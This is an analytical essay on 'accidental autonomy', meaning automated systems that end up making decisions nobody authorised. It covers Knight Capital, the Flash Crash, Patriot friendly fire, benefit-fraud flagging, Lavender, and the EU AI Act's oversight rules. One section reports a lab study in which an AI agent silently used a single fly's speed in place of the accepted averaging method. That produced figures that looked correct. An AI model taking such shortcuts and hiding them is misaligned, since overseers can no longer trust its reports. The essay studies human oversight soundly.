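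Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these as alerts and nobody acted on them. Senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. It also had no procedure for shutting down the router. While trying to fix the problem, its technicians removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started Power Peg on those as well.

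Knight's router clearly met the first condition. It also met the second, mainly because the staff didn't understand what was happening and had no guidance on when to disconnect it. Its speed mattered less, since forty-five minutes is long enough to disconnect a machine.

The Knight case does not meet the third condition. Knight built SMARS to send orders without human approval and would have said so the day before the failure. On 1 August, the router did that job disastrously because of a botched installation. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have caught the missed server.

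Anyone who treats the two questions as independent has to give up Knight as an example of accidental autonomy. A defender of the term might reply that Knight had authorised the router to fill orders, not to trade without limit. But if exceeding the intended limits were enough, the boiler with the minus-sign bug would also count, because the landlord never authorised it to stay off in a frost. So would every other harmful fault in an automated system. The top-right cell of the table would then be empty, and the two questions would no longer be independent.

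The Knight case still shows how small changes build up. Leaving old code on a server, moving a counter and reusing a setting are each fairly harmless, and nine years separated the first from the last. At Knight the result was a malfunction, whereas similar changes at Boeing arguably left software with a decision that nobody had authorized it to make. Small changes can therefore cause both accidental autonomy and ordinary failures.

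Knight's earlier behaviour is better evidence for the concept. In October 2011 one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but didn't consider more broadly whether it could stop its systems from sending bad orders. A company that treats each incident as a separate fault may never find out what its systems can do unchecked.

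### Opacity and limits set in advance

Opacity is another route to accidental autonomy, though it isn't enough by itself. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) gives the example of security services using an opaque program to spot possible threats. The program flags an unarmed person, a mistake nobody could have predicted. But a human reviews the footage and sees no weapon, so no harm follows. In Scharre's terms, the users can still correct the program even though they can't predict its behavior.

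The danger is much greater if the same program is part of a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself. If the weapon is out of communication range, nobody can call off a mistaken attack. Users can limit in advance where and when it operates, but Wood and Rebera argue that opacity may defeat this precaution as well, because users may not know what mistakes the system could make or what would cause them. For example, if the system mistakes umbrellas for rifles, a commander who doesn't know this has no reason to keep it out of use on rainy days.

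This is a good argument against limits that target particular mistakes, but not against cruder limits. Scharre compares two weapons that attack radars. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a known or likely target, while the Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If both had the same targeting flaw, the HARM would have less time and space to find a wrong target, even if nobody knew what the flaw was. An automatic cap on Knight's total exposure would have worked in much the same way, even if nobody knew that Power Peg was still there. But crude limits also make a system less useful, as they would the Harpy, which is meant to search a wide area.

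Opacity has a mixed effect on the third condition. A commander who uses a weapon knowing it is unpredictable has delegated the decision, perhaps recklessly. Opacity is more likely to produce accidental autonomy when people don't realise how little they know. The Patriot operator is an example, though the only thing he or she misunderstood was which mode the battery was in.

### Complex interactions and tight coupling

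A system can also escape control when parts that people understand separately affect each other in ways nobody expected. The sociologist Charles Perrow set out the best-known theory of such accidents in *Normal Accidents* (1984). Scharre draws on it, as does *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute.

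Perrow's theory has two variables. One is *complexity*, or how far the parts of a system can interact in ways that its designers didn't plan and its operators can't readily see. The other is *coupling*, or how directly one part affects the next. In a tightly coupled system there is "no slack or buffer or give between two items". A row of dominoes is tightly coupled but simple, so its collapse is easy to predict. An office with a chaotic filing system is complex but loosely coupled, because fixing a mistake can usually wait a day. Perrow thought that serious accidents were bound to happen eventually in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. He called these accidents "normal" for that reason, though they may be rare.

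His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in 1979. As Scharre retells it, moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left one of their valves closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. A relief valve then opened to release pressure and stuck open, and its indicator light failed too. All this took 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and twenty minutes to find the stuck one.

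Perrow's variables fit two of the conditions for accidental autonomy fairly well. In a complex system, events may combine in a way nobody chose because nobody foresaw it. In a tightly coupled system, people may not have time to control what happens next. But neither variable guarantees that a machine decides anything it shouldn't. At Three Mile Island, the automatic safety devices did only the jobs engineers had given them, so the accident fits Perrow's theory but isn't a clear case of accidental autonomy.

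UNIDIR applies the theory to autonomous weapons and warns against relying on a human as a backup. Extra safeguards can cause accidents, because they add parts that may interact and because they encourage people to take more risks. Aircraft accidents have also happened while the autopilot was working correctly, in some cases because the pilots misunderstood what it was doing. These accidents help show that meeting a specification doesn't guarantee control.

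Supporters of high reliability theory, which UNIDIR also describes, do not share Perrow's pessimism. They believe that good organisation and training can make even very hazardous technology extremely safe. They can cite air traffic control centres and aircraft carrier crews, which have fewer accidents than one might expect. Leveson disputes Perrow's theory on other grounds. Perrow's claim that accidents will happen given enough time is also hard to refute, because a plant with a perfect record may not have run for long enough.

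Still, large numbers can make unlikely accidents almost certain. Scharre notes that the Iraq war involved 60 Patriot batteries and 41,000 sorties by coalition aircraft. The batteries had perhaps millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a target, so even a tiny error rate could kill someone.

### Speed and the Flash Crash

Speed matters most when people have agreed to let a machine act under supervision and it then acts too fast for them to supervise, giving it a kind of autonomy they didn't grant. Scharre's example is a self-driving car in dense motorway traffic, where an inattentive passenger may be able to grab the steering wheel but has "merely the illusion of control". Speed alone doesn't make autonomy accidental, as the airbag shows.

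In financial markets, many machines trade faster than people can react. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. The main indices were already down over 4% that day when they fell another 5–6%, according to the official summary reprinted in *Flash Crash report released* (2010).

At 2:32 p.m. an investment firm, identified by Mother Jones (2010) as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), puts their value at over $4 billion. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* notes that the trader could have sold them as a single block or handled the sale personally, but chose an algorithm.

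The program was set to sell contracts at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If 50,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, its target for the next was 4,500. This is reasonable if heavy trading means that there are plenty of willing buyers. But high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell in fractions of a second, began passing the same contracts back and forth. This increased the volume without adding many buyers who wanted to keep the contracts. The program could therefore sell faster while real demand was falling.

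FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the E-Mini fell about 3% between 2:41 and 2:44. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. In their official report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the CFTC and SEC counted over 20,000 trades at prices more than 60% away from those of moments earlier. The recovery began when an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused trading, according to preliminary slides from the SEC and CFTC (2010).

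The exchange objected to the emphasis on one seller, whose contracts made up only 1.3% of the day's E-Mini volume. Chilton also thought there was "no one culprit". This supports the case for accidental autonomy because it suggests that the crash came from many programs acting together, each perhaps doing roughly what its owner wanted. Firms had delegated their own trading to these programs without anyone deciding to let the programs determine the overall result.

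Nobody effectively controlled the result either. Wood and Rebera say that no human is fast enough to intervene in high-frequency trading. The seller's program had been running for about ten minutes before the worst of the fall, so the seller presumably had time to switch it off, but it could not have switched off anyone else's.

It is hard to say whether the Flash Crash meets the first condition, because it isn't obvious which system made the decision. No single program set those prices, so the system has to be the market as a whole, which has no owner or specification and therefore no clear place in the table. Markets also produced prices that nobody controlled or chose long before computers, and a panic among human traders in 1929 would have met the second and third conditions just as well. The Flash Crash counts as accidental autonomy only if an entire market counts as an automated system,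 and by that standard almost any bad price that computers helped to set would count too.

The regulators' response supports the broader argument. They began a trial of circuit breakers, which halt trading in a share when its price moves too far too quickly. Circuit breakers limit what the programs can do together, and can work even if no program is faulty.

### A danger that exists before the accident

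Perrow's theory is about accidents, whereas accidental autonomy is an arrangement that can exist for years without hurting anyone. MCAS was already able to override a pilot repeatedly before the sensor failed on the Lion Air flight. The boiler controller could have left a bedroom at 9°C during the mild winters, though it didn't. Engineers could therefore look for accidental autonomy in a system with no faults and a perfect safety record, which is probably the best reason to treat it as a distinct risk.

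People looking for accidental autonomy could list the important decisions that a system can settle, and for each one ask who gave the system that authority and who could reverse the decision in time. But the list can only include decisions that someone has thought of, and in complex systems people tend not to think of the dangerous combinations. The method seems practical for a short program that moves one part of an aircraft's tail, but it would have been much harder to use on the stock market in April 2010, the month before the flash crash.

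## When a person approves what the machine has in effect decided

Many organisations use a *decision support system*, software that recommends a decision but formally leaves it to a caseworker, doctor or officer. That person has only nominal control if they nearly always approve the recommendation and have no real way of telling when to reject it, even though they seem to be the one who could reverse the decision.

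### How advice turns into a decision

A city council might buy a program to flag housing benefit claims that look fraudulent. At first, an officer would get ten flagged claims a day and spend 45 minutes on each, reading bank statements and ringing the claimant. At that stage, the program would only be giving advice, which is how the supplier sold it.

The program does well, so the council extends it to other benefits and doesn't replace two officers who retire. The remaining officer now gets 90 claims a day and has five minutes for each. She can't read bank statements in five minutes, so she reads the program's summary.

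Checking also starts to seem pointless. If the program is right 98 times out of 100, she has to examine about 50 claims to find one mistake. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a research review which found that people made more errors by relying too much on a machine when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Improving a program can therefore make people worse at checking it, although the total number of mistakes may still fall.

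After a few years the officer is out of practice. Engineers call this the *out-of-the-loop problem*. John Hawley, a psychologist, worked on the US Army's Patriot air defence system for over 35 years. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) explains that people who monitor an automated system are slower to notice problems and take over than people who operate it themselves, and may eventually lose the skill. Officers who joined the council after the program arrived may never have had the skill, and their approval becomes a formality.

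The council chose to buy the program, extend it and save on salaries, but nobody chose to let it stop people's benefits. If someone had asked the head of the department the day before a scandal, she would have said, wrongly, that officers decide every case, so the program's autonomy was accidental. If she had told officers to approve everything with a score above 80, the claimants might have fared just as badly, but the autonomy would have been delegated. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that if official procedures require soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the cause of that trust is a decision by senior officers, not the operator's bias.

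### What the experiments measured

The council is invented, and its story relies on automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. People can act on wrong advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission). Errors of commission are easier to measure in experiments.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten timed rounds of seven or ten seconds each. In most rounds they gave an answer, received a recommendation and could then change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it was thoroughly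 tested or still in testing, and whether it was right.

People with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance was 25% for people with somewhat more background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do. But the advice was sometimes right, so changing an answer wasn't always a mistake. The advice must also often have matched people's first answers, so the low rates don't show that most people resisted it.

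In a follow-up study, Kahn and colleagues separated good advice from bad. In May 2025 they gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They looked only at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. The cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of these trials and the public in 9.0%, counting trials in which the advice was right. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that the rates were about 8% and 18% when the advice was wrong.

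Both groups were much more likely to reject good advice, which they did in about 45% of trials. Kahn and colleagues call this *algorithm aversion*, but admit that some participants may instead have been confident in their first answer. Rejecting a machine's advice can also be disastrous. In 1988 the combat system on the warship USS Vincennes correctly identified an aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew didn't believe it and shot the airliner down.

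The cadets' results suggest that training helps, although the cadets were volunteers and took the test three years after the public did. It was also easier for people to use their own judgement in the test than it is in the benefits office, because participants committed to an answer before seeing the advice, while the officer sees the program's flag first. The test had only ten rounds, so we can't tell from it what happens to someone after ten thousand claims.

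The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels that an AI had suggested for data. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if correcting it took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. This result is worrying for any office where approving takes one click and refusing means filling in a form.

The effect of time pressure is less certain than the benefits office story implies. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, notes that earlier findings conflict and that the effect may depend on the task.

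Experts doing their own jobs also seem to be harder to mislead. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task and probably wanted to finish quickly. The four that found no bias all tested experts on realistic tasks, and other studies of that kind found much weaker bias when they found any.

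Some professionals come to rely on the machine less over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research on judges in Kentucky who adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their earlier practice. So the decline in the benefits office is plausible but not inevitable, and it is probably more likely where the people checking have little time or status.

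### Checking AI agents in a laboratory

AI agents give people much more to check, because an agent chooses the steps as well as producing the answer. For *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) observed a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex do ordinary lab work.

One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. The agent's figures were within the permitted margin, and the scientists initially thought it had succeeded. They discovered only by reading the record of its work that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly happened to move at close to the average speed.

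Other mistakes can be just as hard to see. The programming language Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame, even though the code still runs and the graph still looks plausible.

Reading the full record takes a long time. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about where US presidents were born. The messages totaled 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

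Passi and Singh argue that people overseeing an agent need to know what it can do, see what it is doing, control it and step in quickly enough. The makers of the systems they studied mostly concentrated on ways to step in, such as approval prompts, and neglected what users needed to know and see. They too call the result "nominal" oversight. They also suggest that a very reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because its users relax.

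The study describes cases and doesn't measure how often oversight fails. In the fruit fly case, oversight eventually worked because specialists whose job was to find failures had time to look for them. The agent's decision also hardly mattered, since nobody was relying on the result. But a busy scientist using the same agent for real work might think she had delegated only the calculation, when the agent was also choosing the method. If nobody checked that choice, it would be a small example of accidental autonomy.

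### The Patriot crews of 2003

The crew of a Patriot battery meant to fire when they shot down a British Tornado in 2003. That makes the case a better example of human approval than the US Navy jet shot down eleven days later, when another battery fired without anyone intending it.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when the Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radars) heading straight for the battery. The system sent an electronic "friend or foe" query and got no reply, probably because the aircraft's equipment had lost power. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they did, killing both airmen.

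The crew had little basis for challenging the computer. Its criteria for recognising such missiles were very broad because they covered weapons from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. Nobody had loaded the codes for another type of friend-or-foe query. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace. The army had also trained them to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the US military's investigation found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules.

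Hawley (2007) writes in the army report *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that the role of Patriot's operators changed "by degrees" over 25 years, from controlling the system to supervising it. The army's original guidance was not to use the automatic mode, which came from Safeguard, an earlier system for defending against nuclear missiles. But after Patriot seemed to do well against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, the army began to rely on automatic mode and, according to Hawley, reduced its crews' training and experience. Tests had shown that the system could misclassify aircraft, but training didn't cover this.

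In 2003, US Patriot units hit friendly aircraft in two of their 11 engagements. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, described the system's operation as "largely automatic". Automatic operation would have suited a heavy missile attack, but Patriot crews faced only nine ballistic missiles, in skies crowded with friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more control.

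An army general asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley considers it unrealistic to expect anyone to stay alert under those conditions. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". This is very close to the idea of accidental autonomy, though he doesn't use the phrase.

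It is less clear that nobody chose this arrangement. Official policy required "positive human control", and the army would probably have said the day before that its crews decided when to fire. But in 1992 Hawley had warned army developers about relying on automatic mode, and they ignored him. By carrying on after that warning, the army at least partly chose the result.

### Target recommendations in Gaza

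Newer military systems can help a small staff find many more targets. Kahn and colleagues report that US units using the Maven Smart System needed 20 people to match a targeting operation that had over 2,000 support staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But presumably some of those 2,000 had spent their time checking targets.

The most disputed case is the Israeli army's use of the Gospel and Lavender systems to recommend targets in Gaza since 2023. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. His sources said officers often spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm the person was a man.

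The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants. It said its information systems were only tools for analysts, who had to verify each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also think reports that reviews lasted seconds were probably wrong. They cite later coverage in the Washington Post and say the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders were willing to accept.

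Outsiders can't settle this without the army's records, but none of these accounts clearly describes accidental autonomy. If the army is right, people were in control. If commanders chose how much confidence was enough, they delegated part of the decision. Abraham's sources said the army had given officers sweeping permission to adopt Lavender's lists after checking a sample, which would also be delegation. The autonomy would be accidental only if commanders believed analysts were checking the targets properly when they weren't.

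### Whether the person could have refused

One could object that the crew that shot down the Tornado did make a decision, even if they made it on bad advice. They could have held their fire, and the British inquiry thought the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if they had waited.

But the crew made only one of the two decisions, which was whether to fire. The computer made the other when it classified the object as a missile, and after that the crew's training and the one-minute limit made firing almost certain. The power to refuse gives someone control only if they can tell when to use it. If the benefits officer can't tell which one of 50 claims the program got wrong, she could overrule it on one at random, but she would usually pick a claim it got right.

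The objection is stronger when an officer has 45 minutes and all the papers but approves the claim without opening the file. She had the time, knowledge and means to refuse, so she had real control and didn't use it. How much blame she deserves is a separate question. Other cases fall in between, because years of uneventful monitoring can wear down a conscientious person's attention.

Records can help to tell these cases apart. Counting how often people override the machine isn't enough, because if officers reject one recommendation in a thousand, either the program is excellent or nobody is checking it. Review times are more informative when they are very short. Someone who approves a 7,230-word record in 20 seconds hasn't read it, but someone who takes an hour may have spent most of that time on something else.

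The best evidence would come from seeded errors, which are wrong recommendations that managers deliberately mix in with the real ones. If officers reject 8 out of 100 seeded errors and also reject 8% of sound recommendations, their refusals don't depend on whether the program is right, and their control is nominal. If they catch 80 of the 100 and reject only 2% of the sound ones, they have substantial control, even at 90 claims a day. Managers could also withhold the recommendation in some cases to see whether officers can still do the job.

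Seeded errors have to resemble real ones, and no army can safely put false targets into a live operation, but it can use exercises instead. Hawley reported in 2017 that mistakes like those of 2003 still happened in tests of Patriot upgrades, especially when events didn't follow the script. This suggests that the crews' control was still weak, even though the army had changed their training and added oversight of firing decisions.

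Evidence of this kind can show that control is nominal, but not that nobody chose to leave it that way. If a manager learns from such evidence that her officers catch only 8% of errors and does nothing, she has accepted the arrangement, and the autonomy is no longer accidental.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and public benefits. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

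Article 14 also names automation bias, and requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware that they may rely too much on a system's output, particularly when the system makes recommendations. The requirement is sensible, but knowing about the bias doesn't give overseers more time to check the output. Article 14 sets no minimum review time and doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch.

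*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats oversight as more a problem of organisation than of interface design. Article 26 of the Act partly recognises this by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A regulator could cite this requirement against the understaffed benefits office, though the council might reply that its officer is well trained and free to reject any claim.

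None of this applies yet, because an amendment postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to most stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, so it would not cover Patriot or Lavender even then.

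## The same loss described as a lack of meaningful human control

Campaigners against autonomous weapons already use the term *meaningful human control* for what the Patriot crews and the benefits officer lacked. Someone who prefers this older term could argue that what matters is whether people control a system, and that accidental autonomy is at most one way of losing that control. Searches found no work on meaningful human control that uses the phrase "accidental autonomy", so nobody in that literature seems to have compared the two. But some of its writers describe unintended losses of control.

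### From a slogan to a list of requirements

Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, introduced the term in a 2013 paper on UK policy that called for "meaningful human control over individual attacks". The philosopher Nathan Wood is sympathetic to the idea, but notes in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2026) that the paper hardly explained what such control would involve.

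The political scientist Heather Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36 later supplied some of the missing detail in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016). The paper starts from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to use force with no human control at all. The second is that a person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation, isn't really in control.

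They conclude that control requires four things. The technology has to be predictable, reliable and transparent. Its user needs accurate information about the intended result, the technology and the place where it will operate. Someone has to start it while that information is still current, and someone has to be able to step in before it's too late. Identifiable people have to answer for what happens.

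Roff and Moyes allow another automated system to intervene when events move too fast for people. The safeguard that paused futures trading during the Flash Crash did much the same. This is a sensible concession, though it means a machine can supply part of the "human" control.

*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) bases its standard on how people use existing weapons. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions, and know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to be sure that an attack is lawful. The weapon's designers must also have tested it, and the military must have trained the operators to control it. A fighter pilot can meet this standard while firing at an aircraft too far away to see, with only seconds to decide and relying entirely on sensors and computers. The crew that shot down the British Tornado had more time, but much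 less reason to trust what the computer showed them.

Neither list of requirements includes a decision to give the machine control. A system can fail to meet them because a general ordered the handover or because nobody was paying attention.

### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the most influential philosophical account. It adapts a theory of moral responsibility on which people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. For example, someone with a phobia may stay indoors while a stranger outside needs help, knowing that they ought to go, because the phobia doesn't respond to that reason. The paper applies the same idea to people and machines working together, and sets two conditions that any system under meaningful human control must meet.

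They call one condition *tracking*. The system's behaviour must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them, so that it would behave differently if those reasons or facts were different. They give the example of a program that sorted photographs of wolves and huskies by detecting snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves. The program seemed to be good at telling the animals apart, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

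The other condition, *tracing*, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

Suppose an ambulance service buys a program that ranks emergency calls by urgency. The supplier trained it on old calls, and the very short ones were mostly misdials and hoaxes, so it learned to rank short calls near the bottom. A man too breathless to say more than his address also makes a short call. While there are ambulances to spare, his low ranking delays his by only a minute or two. But demand rises for several winters, until calls at the bottom of the list wait an hour and a caller's ranking in effect determines whether help arrives in time.

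This is a failure of tracking. Everyone at the service would want the breathless man to go first, but the program responds to the length of his call. Nobody chose this, because the supplier didn't know what the program had learned and the service thought it had bought a way of sorting a list.

Suppose the supplier's engineers find the flaw. They aren't too worried and don't feel responsible for how the program is used, because they assume that dispatchers listen to every call and reorder the list. The service's medical director does feel responsible, since she knows that families will blame her if an ambulance comes late, but she wrongly assumes that the program recognises symptoms. Tracing fails because nobody both understands the program and feels responsible for its use, although nobody decided to leave the choice of patients to a machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the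 same split in an army, between programmers who know a weapon's limits and commanders who overestimate it.

Each condition can also fail without the other. If the supplier retrained the program to recognise breathlessness, it might rank the calls very well, but there might still be nobody who both understood it and expected to answer for it. Conversely, the program could leave the breathless man waiting even though a director arguably met the tracing condition. If she accepted responsibility and had the supplier's test results, she was in a position to understand the program, even if she never read them. Counting that as enough seems too generous to the director, and it's a weakness in how Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven word the condition.

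Their account fits MCAS well. Eight months before the Lion Air crash, they wrote that many airliners had crashed because of wrong sensor data, and gave this as an example of systems that can't respond properly to human reasons. The Lion Air captain had an excellent reason to trim the nose up, but MCAS responded only to a false angle-of-attack reading. It is harder to say whether tracing also failed, because that depends on what individuals at Boeing understood.

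### Explanations and graded control

Article 36's later *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability* points out that if nobody can understand or explain how a weapon works, users can't predict what it will do and it becomes difficult to hold anyone accountable. Civilian law has begun to require that automated systems be explainable and that the people they harm be given an explanation. Article 36 proposes a similar legal requirement for weapons, which would rule out some kinds altogether. It would also give officials something to check while a new weapon is in development, and help courts judge how people used the weapons that remained legal.

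A requirement like this might well have helped the ambulance service, because someone would have had to explain why short calls ranked so low. It would have helped less with MCAS. An engineer could have explained that system in a paragraph, but Boeing had left it out of the manual.

People also disagree about whether every weapon needs the same amount of human control. Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, whom Wood cites on this point, argue that some need less than others. They are less worried about Iron Dome, an Israeli defence against incoming projectiles, than about a newer version of the Harpy that can search for radars for up to nine hours, during which civilians may enter the area. Whatever the weapon, they want people to catch the mistakes that its built-in safeguards miss, answer for the results and make the moral judgements, but the amount of control this takes can vary. By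 default, they want a high level of human control over choosing and attacking targets, which states could relax only by international agreement, for particular weapons and uses.

The default is the part that helps prevent accidental autonomy, because anyone who wants less human control has to ask for it. An army could not lawfully come to rely on automatic mode out of habit, as the US Army did with Patriot. But an army that has done so may sincerely report that its crews make the decisions, so someone would have to check what the crews actually do.

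### Control exercised beforehand

Wood thinks people can control a weapon without watching it or being able to call it back. He imagines an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations to find its targets. It can tell a tank from a car, but not from a bulldozer. A commander who knows this can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or send it at night, when farmers aren't working. The commander can also choose a weapon with a short range, set it to switch off after an hour, or require a match from several sensors before it attacks. With enough of these limits, the weapon's behaviour stays close to what the commander wanted.

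Wood calls the demand for direct control over every attack a "ban in disguise". Such a requirement would rule out anti-missile defences that armies have used for decades, because these often have to fire without waiting for a person.

Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report by a Stockholm peace research institute and the Red Cross, also recommend limiting a weapon's targets, range and running time. But they would combine these limits with control of the surroundings, for instance by keeping civilians out of the area, and with human supervision where necessary. They are more cautious than Wood because the user of an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly what it will hit, or when and where.

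Wood rejects the tracking condition. In his example, he sets his office thermostat to 72°F, forgetting that a colleague whose illness makes a cold room dangerous is coming to a meeting. The thermostat can't respond to this reason for turning up the heating. But Wood says he still controls the thermostat, and that the fault is his own forgetfulness.

This is very close to the case of the boiler controller and the cold bedroom. If Wood's reasoning applies to the boiler, the landlord had control and used it carelessly, so there was no worrying kind of autonomy. But Wood also says control requires competence, meaning that people must know a machine well enough to foresee roughly what it will do. The Lion Air pilots lacked that knowledge, and so does a landlord who has never heard of the sensor in the hall.

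Wood's commander has the advantage of knowing about the bulldozers. Boeing limited how far MCAS could move the tail each time it activated, but didn't effectively limit how many times it could activate. An engineer would have had to see repeated activation as a danger before setting that second limit. People usually miss this step when accidental autonomy is the problem.

Wood is more critical of software that only gives advice. A weapon that a competent commander sends out within limits extends that commander's will, whereas people who defer to a machine's recommendations "offload" their will onto it. On this view, the benefits officer who approves every claim may have less control than a commander whose weapon is out of reach. People can offload decisions gradually, without anyone ordering them to, so this argument is probably the closest Wood comes to the idea of accidental autonomy. *Stop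 Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) also lists a loss of meaningful control among the concerns about military decision support.

### Definitions by function and by design

If nobody recognises a system as autonomous, a law about autonomous systems may still apply to it, depending on how the law defines them.

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, defines autonomous weapons by what they do. A weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The Red Cross uses nearly the same definition. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the United Nations' group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons, similarly covers weapons that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention.

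The maker's intentions don't matter under this kind of test. A Patriot battery in automatic mode counts as autonomous even if its manual describes the crew as being in charge, and a landmine arguably counts too. The directive then requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Among other things, the weapon must be easy for trained operators to understand and have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

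The EU AI Act appears to use a design test instead. Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A manufacturer might therefore argue that its product falls outside the Act because nobody designed it to be autonomous.

That argument would probably fail. "Varying levels" includes low ones, and the Act's preamble explains autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". The ambulance program ranks calls without anyone's help, so it qualifies even if the supplier thinks of it as a sorting tool.

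An unrecognised autonomous system is more likely to fall outside the definition for another reason, such as the requirement that a system *infer* how to produce its outputs. The preamble excludes systems that simply carry out rules written by people, which seems to rule out both MCAS and the boiler controller. (Aircraft are mainly regulated under aviation law anyway.) Wood and colleagues adopt a definition of AI that they say follows EU and US views. It includes learning from data and improving one's own behaviour, and MCAS could do neither.

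Another reason is that the Act's strictest requirements depend largely on a system's intended purpose. Its list of high-risk systems includes programs intended to rank emergency calls, so the ambulance service would be covered once those rules apply. But suppose the service had bought a program that predicts how long calls will last, to help plan its shifts, and busy dispatchers had begun using the predictions to choose which call to take next. An organisation that gives a system a new, high-risk purpose takes on the provider's legal duties, but perhaps nobody at the service would notice that the purpose had changed.

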